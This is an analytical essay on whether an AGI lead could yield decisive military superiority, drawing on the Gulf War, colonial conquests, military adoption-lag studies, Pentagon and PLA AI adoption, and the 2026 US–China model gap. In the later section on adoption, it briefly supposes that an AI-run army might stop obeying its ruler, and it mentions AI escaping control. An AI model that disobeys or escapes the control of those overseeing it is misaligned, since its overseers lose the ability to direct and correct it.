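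Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, goes further and calls air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He argues that the bombing did not badly damage Iraqi troops' ability to move, communicate, get supplies or keep fighting, and did not destroy enough of them to explain their defeat. He gives more weight to the superior training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and to the poor timing of Iraq's invasion. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post about his article, finds the evidence inconclusive. The claim that air power was not necessary is especially hard to defend, since the ground troops only fought Iraqis who had already spent weeks under air attack.

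Press's argument weakens the idea that a state could win by striking from a distance without ever fighting on the ground. Technology is still part of his explanation, because he includes the ground troops' equipment.

#### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle thinks that neither better technology nor better soldiers alone can explain the Coalition's low losses. The US Marines fought largely with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its M1A1s. At the Army's desert training centre, American units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles to a highly skilled opponent that simulated T-72s. But skill had been very unequal in earlier wars too, and no winner had suffered so few losses. His explanation is that the Coalition's technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than similar mistakes had been in the past.

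His example is a battle fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting. An American cavalry troop with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles ran into a Republican Guard brigade and destroyed 69 armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 and lost one to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only features on a flat desert, so the Americans could see where to aim, and tank shells went straight through the sand. Iraqi lookouts also failed to send a warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews were used to leaving their tanks for shelters when they heard explosions, so some tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

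The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army rebuilt the battle on a computer, vehicle by vehicle, and reran it with different technology and mistakes. The simulated American force had about 68 armoured vehicles. The table gives Biddle's main results.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
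| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, American losses rose about 25-fold and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. With thermal sights, American crews could see much further through the blowing sand than the Iraqis could, but they could not see a tank hidden below ground. The two sides therefore met at close range, where the American advantage was much smaller. In another run, the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the Americans advanced in a strung-out formation, as poorly trained units often do. The Americans lost more than 25 vehicles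 despite all their technology.

Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less when both are skilled. If he is right, the Gulf War is a poor guide to a war between an AGI leader and an equally capable rival, but a better guide to what the leader could do to a badly trained army.

In the same table, however, correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis. They needed to do nearly everything right, which few armies manage for long. An AI that watched the whole battlefield might find whichever mistake a defender made, and the defender could not easily know which mistakes the AI could exploit. A larger technological gap could also make good practice ineffective. If the Americans had been able to see through a metre of soil, digging in would not have saved the Iraqi tanks.

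The simulation covers one battle in open desert and keeps American tactics the same when the Iraqis improve. Real commanders who lost their first few vehicles might have pulled back and called in artillery or aircraft. The figure of almost 50 is therefore probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

#### How far the comparison holds

The Coalition's lead also consisted of weapons it had already built. The United States had been producing M1 tanks for more than a decade, and its crews had trained on them for years. The United States also had more than five months to ship its forces to Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did not attack the ports. A state that obtained designs 20 years ahead of its rival's would be in a much weaker position than the Coalition was until it had built the weapons in quantity and learned to use them.

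The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can bring conventional dominance over a weaker state, but it cannot show whether such a lead would overcome nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The dominance lasted, since Iraq could not replace its losses under sanctions, and in 2003 the United States beat it again in about three weeks. Larger rivals had time to respond. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, China modernised its forces with the same kinds of technology and concentrated on keeping American carriers away from its coast. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) adds that Chinese military writers learned much about technology from the war but paid too little attention to the Coalition's better training.

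### Whether better technology predicts victory

One war cannot show how much technology usually matters, so Biddle compared three kinds of explanation for victory across many wars and battles in his 2004 book, *Military Power*. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises them as numbers, technology and how an army uses its forces.

Biddle used three datasets. The Correlates of War data cover the resources and outcomes of whole wars, CDB90 covers individual battles, and MILTECH records how advanced each side's weapons were. He measured success by casualties, ground gained and the length of the fighting. He measured numerical strength with figures such as population, economic output, military spending and troop numbers. He tested both the general state of weapons technology in each period and one side's technological lead over the other.

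The usual measures of military strength predicted winners about as well as a coin toss. A technological lead was only weakly related to battle results. The data contradicted most of the predictions Biddle drew from theories based on numbers or technology, and wholly or mostly supported most of those he drew from his own theory.

He could test that theory only indirectly, because none of the datasets records how well an army hid, spread out or coordinated its troops. One of his methods was to check whether battle results became more varied over the twentieth century. If modern weapons destroy careless armies but do much less to careful ones, some results should have become very lopsided while others stayed much as before. He also used a country's identity as a rough substitute for its skill, which is a serious weakness because its army can get much better or worse within a few years.

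Two of his case studies support the statistics. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with hardly any tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, mainly because they had better tactics. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with massed tanks, heavy bombing and many more men than the Germans, but they advanced in the open against a deep, well-hidden defence and failed to break through.

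These findings are strong evidence against the belief that a somewhat better weapon usually wins. They are much weaker evidence about very large leads, because the data contain few of them. In the land wars that Scharre cites from Biddle's work, the opponents' technology was on average less than three years apart. Even if technology mattered little across such small gaps, it could still matter a great deal across a much larger one. If an AGI lead produced a gap of 20 years, it would lie far outside most of the evidence.

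Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to a technological leader. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once he controlled for development, the effects of culture and education were no longer significant, and democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse. Rich countries can afford better weapons, maintenance and training together, so development may capture the combination that Biddle considers important. An AGI that made its owner much richer could bring the same benefits. But the richer countries in Beckley's data had usually been richer than their opponents for decades, whereas a country with AGI might have pulled ahead only two years before a war.

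Skill on the battlefield does not guarantee victory in a war either. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) reproduces eight cases, collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, in which better soldiers succeeded against enemies with equal or superior technology. Two are Germany's campaigns against the Soviet Union and the Western Allies in the Second World War. Germany lost both to enemies who could replace the soldiers and machines they lost.

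### The Aztecs and other colonial conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The technological gap between the Spanish and the Aztecs was far larger than any in Biddle's data. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. The Aztecs had never seen horses or guns, and they fought with stone blades against steel swords and armour.

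Even so, the Spaniards nearly lost. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove them out and killed several hundred in one night. The Aztecs also adapted quickly. They fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horses, learned to dodge cannon fire and drove stakes into the lake around the city to trap Spanish boats. But they could not make steel, breed horses or produce gunpowder, and the war ended in about two years.

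Cortés came back in 1521 with around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had fought for decades. In the meantime, smallpox had arrived and killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including the emperor who had led the resistance. The Spaniards used small warships to take control of the surrounding lake and stop food from reaching the city, which fell after a siege of nearly three months.

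It is impossible to say how much of this victory was due to technology. Tlaxcala had never managed to conquer the Aztecs on its own, and the Spaniards would probably have died without its help. As in the Gulf War, several advantages reinforced one another. Spain went on to rule Mexico for three centuries, relying heavily on local nobles to govern.

The Battle of Omdurman in 1898 is a clearer example of weapons deciding the result. A British-led army of about 25,000, most of them Egyptian and Sudanese, faced around 50,000 followers of the ruler of Sudan. The British side had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats. In one morning it killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. No epidemic had weakened the ruler's army, and it had rifles, though mostly older ones. A lead of a few decades in weapons was therefore enough for a decisive victory, as Aschenbrenner would predict. But the ruler's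 army also charged across open ground in daylight, and Biddle thinks modern weapons are most deadly against troops who make that kind of mistake.

Other peoples escaped conquest by getting similar weapons. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from Europe, including Italy, and used them to destroy an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In southern Chile, the Mapuche took up horses and held off the Spanish for more than two centuries.

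Hariri and Wingender note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* that scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason, and sometimes the main one, for Europe's domination of much of the world. These conquests are the strongest historical evidence that a large lead can be decisive. They also suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether the weaker side can buy, copy or steal what it lacks. A China that already had good AI and the world's largest manufacturing industry would be closer to Ethiopia in 1896 than to the Aztecs, unless the leader's AI moved so far ahead that China could no longer use what it copied.

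| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | Rival's answer | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | One faster ship with more heavy guns | Under 3 years | Similar ships, then submarines | Little from being first; Britain stayed ahead by building more |
| V-2 | No Allied equivalent | About 7 months of use | False reports, then capture of the launch areas | Almost nothing |
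| Me 262 | Small in technology, large in single combat | Under a year | More aircraft and attacks on airfields | Some successful air battles |
| American nuclear monopoly | Sole possession, but few bombs | 4 years | A large army and its own bomb | Some deterrence, no control of Soviet policy |
| Gulf War | About 12 to more than 30 years, depending on the weapon | At least 12 years against Iraq | No effective answer from Iraq | The liberation of Kuwait |
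| Conquest of the Aztecs | Steel, guns, horses and ships against stone weapons | Until the conquest, 2 years later | New tactics and one major victory | Three centuries of rule, with help from allies and disease |

### Military victory and political control

In 1991 the United States achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait. It did not remove Saddam Hussein, who soon crushed uprisings against him and stayed in power for another 12 years. Biddle calls the political outcome disappointing, and Lacquement's *The Gulf War 30 Years Later* (2020) questions the common view that the war was a clear success.

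The United States had more ambitious aims in Afghanistan and Iraq. In late 2001, American aircraft and a few hundred special forces and intelligence officers helped Afghan militias overthrow the Taliban in about two months. In 2003, American and British forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Insurgents then fought the Americans for years with rifles and homemade bombs. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in Iraq by the end of 2011, the great majority after Baghdad fell. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in August 2021, after 20 years of war.

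Technology helped far less in these later stages because the Americans could not easily tell insurgents from farmers, and because killing insurgents did not make people support the new government. Weisiger expects AGI to leave much of this problem in place. He does not believe there is a perfect message that would persuade people to act against their core interests. If people suspected that an enemy's AI had written what they were reading, they might resist even harder. He also points out that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so a nuclear monopoly might still not settle everyday disputes.

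A shortage of troops was a large part of the difficulty, and AGI could change that. Military planners commonly estimate that an occupation needs about 20 troops for every 1,000 people. By that ratio, Iraq, with about 25 million people, needed 500,000 troops, around three times as many as the United States and its allies kept there. China, with 1.4 billion people, would need 28 million. No state could recruit such a force, but Binder expects an automated economy to produce tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police that never disobey and AI that checks every citizen for dissent.

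The rule is rough, and it does not show whether robots could do a soldier's work in an occupied city, which would include repairing the water supply and settling quarrels as well as watching people. But an occupier that cared only about obedience could ignore much of that work. The American failures came from trying to build friendly governments that could survive alone, with soldiers whom voters wanted home. A ruthless state with robots would face neither constraint. Winners have also sometimes kept political control. Britain governed Sudan, formally together with Egypt, for more than half a century after Omdurman, and Japan and Germany accepted occupation after their total defeat in 1945.

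Limited aims are easier to achieve. Malkasian recalls in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that a months-long bombing campaign compelled Serbia to give in over Kosovo in 1999, although Kosovar fighters were also active on the ground. An AGI leader that wanted a province or a change of policy could gain a lot without governing anyone. It would need political control only to achieve complete domination as Bostrom defines it.

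### How much the rarity of wonder weapons proves

Sceptics can argue statistically from this history. Inventors and generals have promised many "wonder weapons" that would decide a war by themselves, and almost none did, so the default assumption should be that the next one will disappoint too.

Many new weapons have failed to provide a decisive advantage. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes the US Navy's rail gun, which fires shells with electricity instead of explosives. Officials called it revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over 15 years, partly because the barrels wore out too fast. A former Air Force secretary suggested that a laser carried on a large aircraft might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip, but the Pentagon put it in storage in 2011. Russia's hypersonic missiles have not been decisive in Ukraine,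 where air defences have shot many down.

Even successful weapons have needed the right tactics. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy believed that armies had truly matched their weapons with a way of using them only six times in military history. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says many people took the success of precision weapons in the Gulf War as proof that technology alone had transformed war. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official most associated with the idea of military revolutions, had always said that new organisations and methods were needed as well.

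The two atomic bombs dropped in August 1945 come closest to a case of a new weapon deciding a war by itself, since Japan surrendered within days of the second. But American submarines and bombers had already ruined Japan's economy, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week the bombs fell. Historians still disagree about how much each of these contributed to the surrender.

The argument that new weapons are rarely decisive is a reasonable warning about any particular weapon. It is much weaker as a forecast for AGI, partly because it depends on which cases people choose to count. An article about excessive optimism will naturally give more space to the rail gun than to radar. A list of wars also leaves out cases where one side was so far ahead that the other gave in without fighting.

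There are also few good cases. Suppose someone found five independent examples of a large lead, and none was decisive. That would still happen 5 percent of the time if large leads were decisive in 45 percent of cases. If none of 20 examples were decisive, the rate could still be 14 percent by the same standard. Neither rate is low enough to justify ignoring the danger, and there have not been 20 large leads in wars between great powers.

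AGI also differs from a single new weapon because it could invent many. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". If each new weapon had a 2 percent chance of being decisive, and these chances were independent, an AGI that developed 50 weapons would have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one decisive weapon.

In practice the chances would not be independent. All 50 weapons might have to come from the same overloaded factories, and the same tunnels or nuclear submarines might protect the rival against all of them. The leader would also have to find out which of the 50 was decisive, perhaps without a war to test them in. Still, anyone who argues from the failure of past weapons to be decisive has to explain why a state that could produce new weapons far faster would keep failing.

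The Industrial Revolution may be the nearest historical parallel to a general means of inventing weapons. Around 1850 Britain made about half of the world's iron and led in steam engines and machine tools. Its steam-powered gunboats had helped defeat China in 1842, and its navy was the strongest in the world. Britain could dictate terms to many weaker states, but it never controlled France, Russia or Germany, which bought British machines, hired British engineers and built their own industries.

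Britain's rivals in 1850 took several decades to copy its industry. Britain was also much smaller than some of them, and its industry grew by only a few percent a year. If an AGI leader's economy doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, its rivals would have far less time to copy its methods, but they would also have AI to help them.

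## Studies of how fast armed forces adopt new technology

The state that invents a new kind of weapon is not always the first to learn how to fight with it. The British navy built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to win battles with carriers. Adoption lag is the time between when a technology first exists and when armed forces use it effectively at scale. To gain decisive military superiority, an AGI leader would have to get through this lag before its rivals caught up.

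### Money and disruption

Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains such cases with his adoption-capacity theory, in which the money and organisational change an innovation requires determine who adopts it and how fast. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian buyers help pay for development. The organisational change required depends on how far the innovation alters what a force sees as its main job and whether it threatens the highest-status officers.

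Carriers required a lot of both. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch aircraft that spotted targets for battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and found it easier to imagine a fleet whose aircraft did the fighting. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

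The theory implies that expensive innovations favour rich states, while disruptive ones give newcomers a chance to overtake the leader. A costly new sensor that didn't change anyone's job would suit the United States well, but its air force would find it harder to accept a cheap drone swarm that made fighter pilots unnecessary.

Horowitz thinks AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than it resembles a weapon, because it improves many other technologies. Since companies develop it for shopping, farming and share trading and sell it widely, armed forces around the world may get it quickly, and the first to use it may not stay ahead for long. But he says being first would be worth more if the most important military uses came from secret military research, or if training the best AI cost so much that only the richest states could afford it.

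He was writing about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and left AGI aside because experts disagreed about whether it was close. One of his assumptions is also out of date. In 2018, running a finished model took far less computing power than training it, so a state that obtained the software could use it without much hardware. Today's best models solve harder problems when they use more computing power on each one, so a rival that stole an AGI would need a large number of chips to use it as effectively as the leader did.

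Horowitz expected the Pentagon to find its Maven project fairly easy to adopt, because software that analyses drone video doesn't threaten pilots' careers. He contrasted it with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, which the US military declined to fund because of what he saw as bureaucratic resistance. His judgement of Maven has held up, with more than 100,000 Pentagon personnel using the system by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

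### Four decades for electricity

Technologies with many uses may spread more slowly than single weapons. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) study "general-purpose technologies", which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and bring their full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around them. Electricity is their main example. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

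Armed forces were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not equip its air force with complete radio sets until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations. Its captains were used to commanding their ships independently at sea and did not want to take orders from the shore.

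Ding and Dafoe compare the adoption of electricity with that of the submarine, a much narrower technology. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. They conclude that people underestimate how long AI will take to transform armed forces. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

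That date depends on one historical case and on the choice of starting point. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies produce benefits sooner. Partial adoption can also matter. British radio intelligence did much to defeat German submarines in the First World War, decades before electrification was complete. Electricity also required new motors, wiring and buildings, whereas a software update can reach thousands of computers overnight.

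Horowitz suggests that commercial technology could narrow the gap between armed forces, but Ding and Dafoe expect it to favour those with a strong civilian industry behind them. In their view, owning one dynamo does not mean a force has adopted electricity. Russia's army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought a great deal of equipment, and in 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on imported parts. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to its marching orders. Russia's best submarines were as good as any foreign ones, so general backwardness cannot fully explain its weakness in military electrical technology.

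By this reasoning, Russia would struggle to make full use of an AGI even if it obtained a copy. The theory gives the United States much less reason to expect this of China, which has a large AI industry of its own. Ding and Dafoe think a wide pool of AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers.

### Copying complex weapons

A leader might keep its advantage for longer if rivals could not copy its technology. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that copying has become much harder. Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter aircraft, despite foreign investment, trade and extensive spying.

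In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), an interview in The Diplomat, the two brothers explain that stolen designs leave out much of what engineers and factory workers know from experience. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of parts, and an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can destroy an engine. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. It has since put its own engines into its J-20 stealth fighters, so lack of experience delayed China by decades but did not stop it.

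If AGI designed weapons this complex, a rival that stole the plans might need years to build them. The leader's own factories would have no experience making them either, though. An AGI could predict many likely faults, but workers would still discover others on the production line.

The argument also does not cover simple weapons. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli called the earlier excitement about drone warfare "surreal" and said that basic countermeasures greatly limited what drones could do. Three years later, cheap drones began to transform the war in Ukraine. AGI itself may be easier to copy than a jet engine, because someone who steals a trained model gets the finished product instead of a plan for making it. The stolen model could also help the thief's engineers work out what stolen weapon designs left out.

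### The Pentagon in 2026

American forces have recently adopted AI for office work much faster than Ding and Dafoe's history would suggest. When President Trump's second term began in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI, mostly models built in-house. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models. By September 2026, Harper reports, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Staff had also built 100,000 AI agents for their work.

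Officials' figures are inconsistent. A day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Harper's total. Neither number measures how much better the armed forces fight. Most of the work is clerical, such as generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Using a model to write the same reports faster is like replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. Pruet and colleagues make a similar comparison and suggest that people may not yet have found the best ways to use AI.

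Security checks also delay adoption. ChatGPT became available to the public in November 2022, but the Pentagon did not approve it for unclassified work on GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In June, OpenAI had expected the launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). A delay of nearly two months would hardly matter if the United States led by several years, but would use up much of a lead of a few months.

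The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of the total. Most of that money was for drones and other vehicles, with much less for software. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, which makes it hard to know how many more specialists it needs.

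Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process." He compared a force that cannot absorb AI to someone offered a feast with their jaw wired shut. Other national security experts they interviewed also often called adoption the decisive factor. These experts know the obstacles well from careers spent trying to change large organisations, but none has seen an organisation adopt a technology that could do much of the work of adoption.

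### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also lose access to a model that already works. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the terms, and it refused. In early March he declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from the court's opinion in the case that followed. The removal order came during the war with Iran, in which American forces were using Claude as part of Maven.

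On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's decision, finding that the department had ample support for its view of the risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

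The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, such as Google and OpenAI, whose models were nearly as good. A similar dispute would be far more damaging if only one company had AGI, because the government might lose months of its lead, give in to the company's conditions or try to take control of the company. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government, so China might avoid this delay.

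### Chinese plans

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made AI central to their modernisation. President Xi Jinping has described three steps: mechanisation (acquiring modern weapons), "informatization" (connecting them with information technology) and "intelligentization" (using AI to manage the resulting data and automate the weapons). He wants the PLA to be a world-class force by mid-century.

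*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Most of the articles concern the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Chinese researchers are working on AI that spots radar jamming, guesses the purpose of an approaching drone, combines data from land, sea, air and space, and coordinates swarms. They also write a lot about logistics. Local army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage their warehouses, and researchers propose using it to predict equipment failures.

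Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what PLA units do. The articles are better evidence of China's priorities than of its abilities. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that, in tests, one operator could control more than 200 drones. Ukrainian units have flown groups of three to eight in combat, but the Chinese drones faced no jamming or fire.

PLA authors also complain of obstacles much like the Pentagon's, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. Data may be hard to get, since China has not fought a major war since 1979. One group of logistics researchers writes that AI cannot yet direct battlefield supplies as they would like, partly because its algorithms are unreliable. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escaping control or causing a war to escalate. This could mean that the PLA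 will adopt AI with fewer precautions than the United States, or only that its officers avoid these subjects in print.

Almost all of this writing is about improving existing operations, but in January 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published a full-page article on AGI and war. It was written by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They accept that today's language models may only improve existing weapons, but they argue that AGI would speed up science itself and make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. The side that feared such an attack might strike first. They advise the PLA to learn how to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI.

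The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so official documents that seem to announce a race for AGI may refer to ordinary AI with many uses. The meaning is clear in Rong and Hu's PLA Daily article, which uses the English letters "AGI" and describes intelligence on a par with that of humans. Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about adoption. Its plan for AI in the economy, published in August 2025, set targets of 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The PLA Daily article shows that senior Chinese military thinkers have considered the possibility of a decisive AGI attack, but it gives two scholars' opinions rather than a national strategy, and no visible series of similar articles followed.

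### Whether AGI could remove its own adoption lag

Every technology in these studies required people to learn how to use it, but AGI could do much of that learning itself. By May 1945 Britain's Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers had 158,000 officers and men, many of them needed because the army had acquired so much electrical equipment. An AGI could give every unit expert advice as soon as there were computers to run it on. It could also write the code that connects new systems to old ones, redesign procedures and train each soldier individually, though the army would still need people or robots to carry out repairs. Ding and Dafoe blame electricity's slow spread largely on the need for new skills and new ways of organising, so AGI's ability to help with both is a serious objection to their forecast for the 2050s.

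AGI could also run new autonomous units, which might avoid much of the resistance that Horowitz describes. He expects younger organisations to adopt new methods more easily, and an autonomous unit would have no pilots trying to protect their careers. Ukraine similarly made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. But new units still have to compete with existing ones for money and share airspace and radio frequencies with them.

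The benefit to the leader of a shorter adoption lag would depend on whether its rival's lag also changes. The leader's military advantage lasts as long as its AI lead plus the rival's adoption lag, minus the leader's own adoption lag. In these hypothetical cases, the leader gets AGI one year before the rival.

| Leader's adoption lag | Rival's adoption lag | Who fields AGI-based forces first |
|---|---|---|
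| 3 years | 3 years | Leader, by 1 year |
| 3 years | 6 years | Leader, by 4 years |
| 5 years | 3 years | Rival, by 1 year |
| 1 year | About 7 months | Leader, by about 7 months |

In the last case, AGI cuts the lags from the previous case by four-fifths, from five years to one for the leader and from three years to about seven months for its rival. The leader still adopts more slowly than its rival, but it now keeps most of the advantage it would have lost. If AGI shortens everyone's adoption lag, being first to AGI matters more and skill at adoption matters less. This possibility is an important reason not to assume that armed forces that were slow to adopt past technologies would be slow with AGI.

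War also shortens the lag, as Ukraine's drone production shows. Governments at war buy equipment they would otherwise have debated for years, and they dismiss officers who resist adopting it. But an AGI leader that wanted overwhelming forces before a war began would have to act with the same urgency in peacetime, and its rivals would probably notice and hurry too.

AGI could do less to shorten delays that come from people deciding whether to use it. Horowitz notes that senior officers' trust depends partly on whether a technology behaves predictably and whether anyone can explain what it does. An AGI could run millions of simulated battles to show that its plans work, but a cautious general might not believe a test the AGI had designed for itself. Exercises with real forces would be more convincing but would take longer. A dictator might worry that an army run by AI would stop obeying him.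 He might also prefer such an army, because rulers who distrust their own people have good reason to rely on machines, as Horowitz points out.

Legal delays depend on courts and legislatures. AI can draft a contract or a legal brief in minutes, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court eight months after the order to remove Claude. Congress also decides each year what the armed forces may buy. A government can suspend many of its own rules in an emergency, so these delays last only as long as political leaders accept them.

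Political resistance may be harder to overcome, because the people who stand to lose from a change often understand it well. American captains rejected radio even though it worked. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to give the US Navy a proper radio system. An AGI might design a better force in a week and still have to persuade admirals to give up their ships and members of Congress to close factories in their districts. It might be extremely persuasive, but its opponents could use AI to argue back.

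The last delay is replacing existing missiles, ships and aircraft, which would take years even with robot factories. Computing power is also short. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon did not have enough capacity for all the AI people wanted to use. An AGI leader would have to decide whether to use its chips for research, the economy or the armed forces.

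These limits matter least for uses that need few new machines, such as intelligence analysis and planning. A determined government could adopt these within months, so a one-year lead could be long enough to benefit from them but too short to build a new kind of force.

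## Measurements and forecasts of how long an AI lead would last

In 2026, testers estimated that the best Chinese AI models were two to eight months behind the best American ones. None of these models is AGI, so the estimates show only how large a lead the United States might start with if AGI came soon. The lead's military value would also depend on how much AI research sped up afterwards and how quickly China could copy the results.

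### The gap between models

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed and available only through their makers' services. Analysts can therefore often use one comparison to estimate both the American lead over China and the lead of closed models over open ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well or better to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The count continues until a stronger open-weight model appears, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days,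 although neither model had changed. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China was ahead among models that anyone can download.

New models arrive in jumps, so the gap depends heavily on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different index at its launch in October, when the leader had 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). An average over many months is more reliable. Using its own combined index, Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months; its earlier figure was three.

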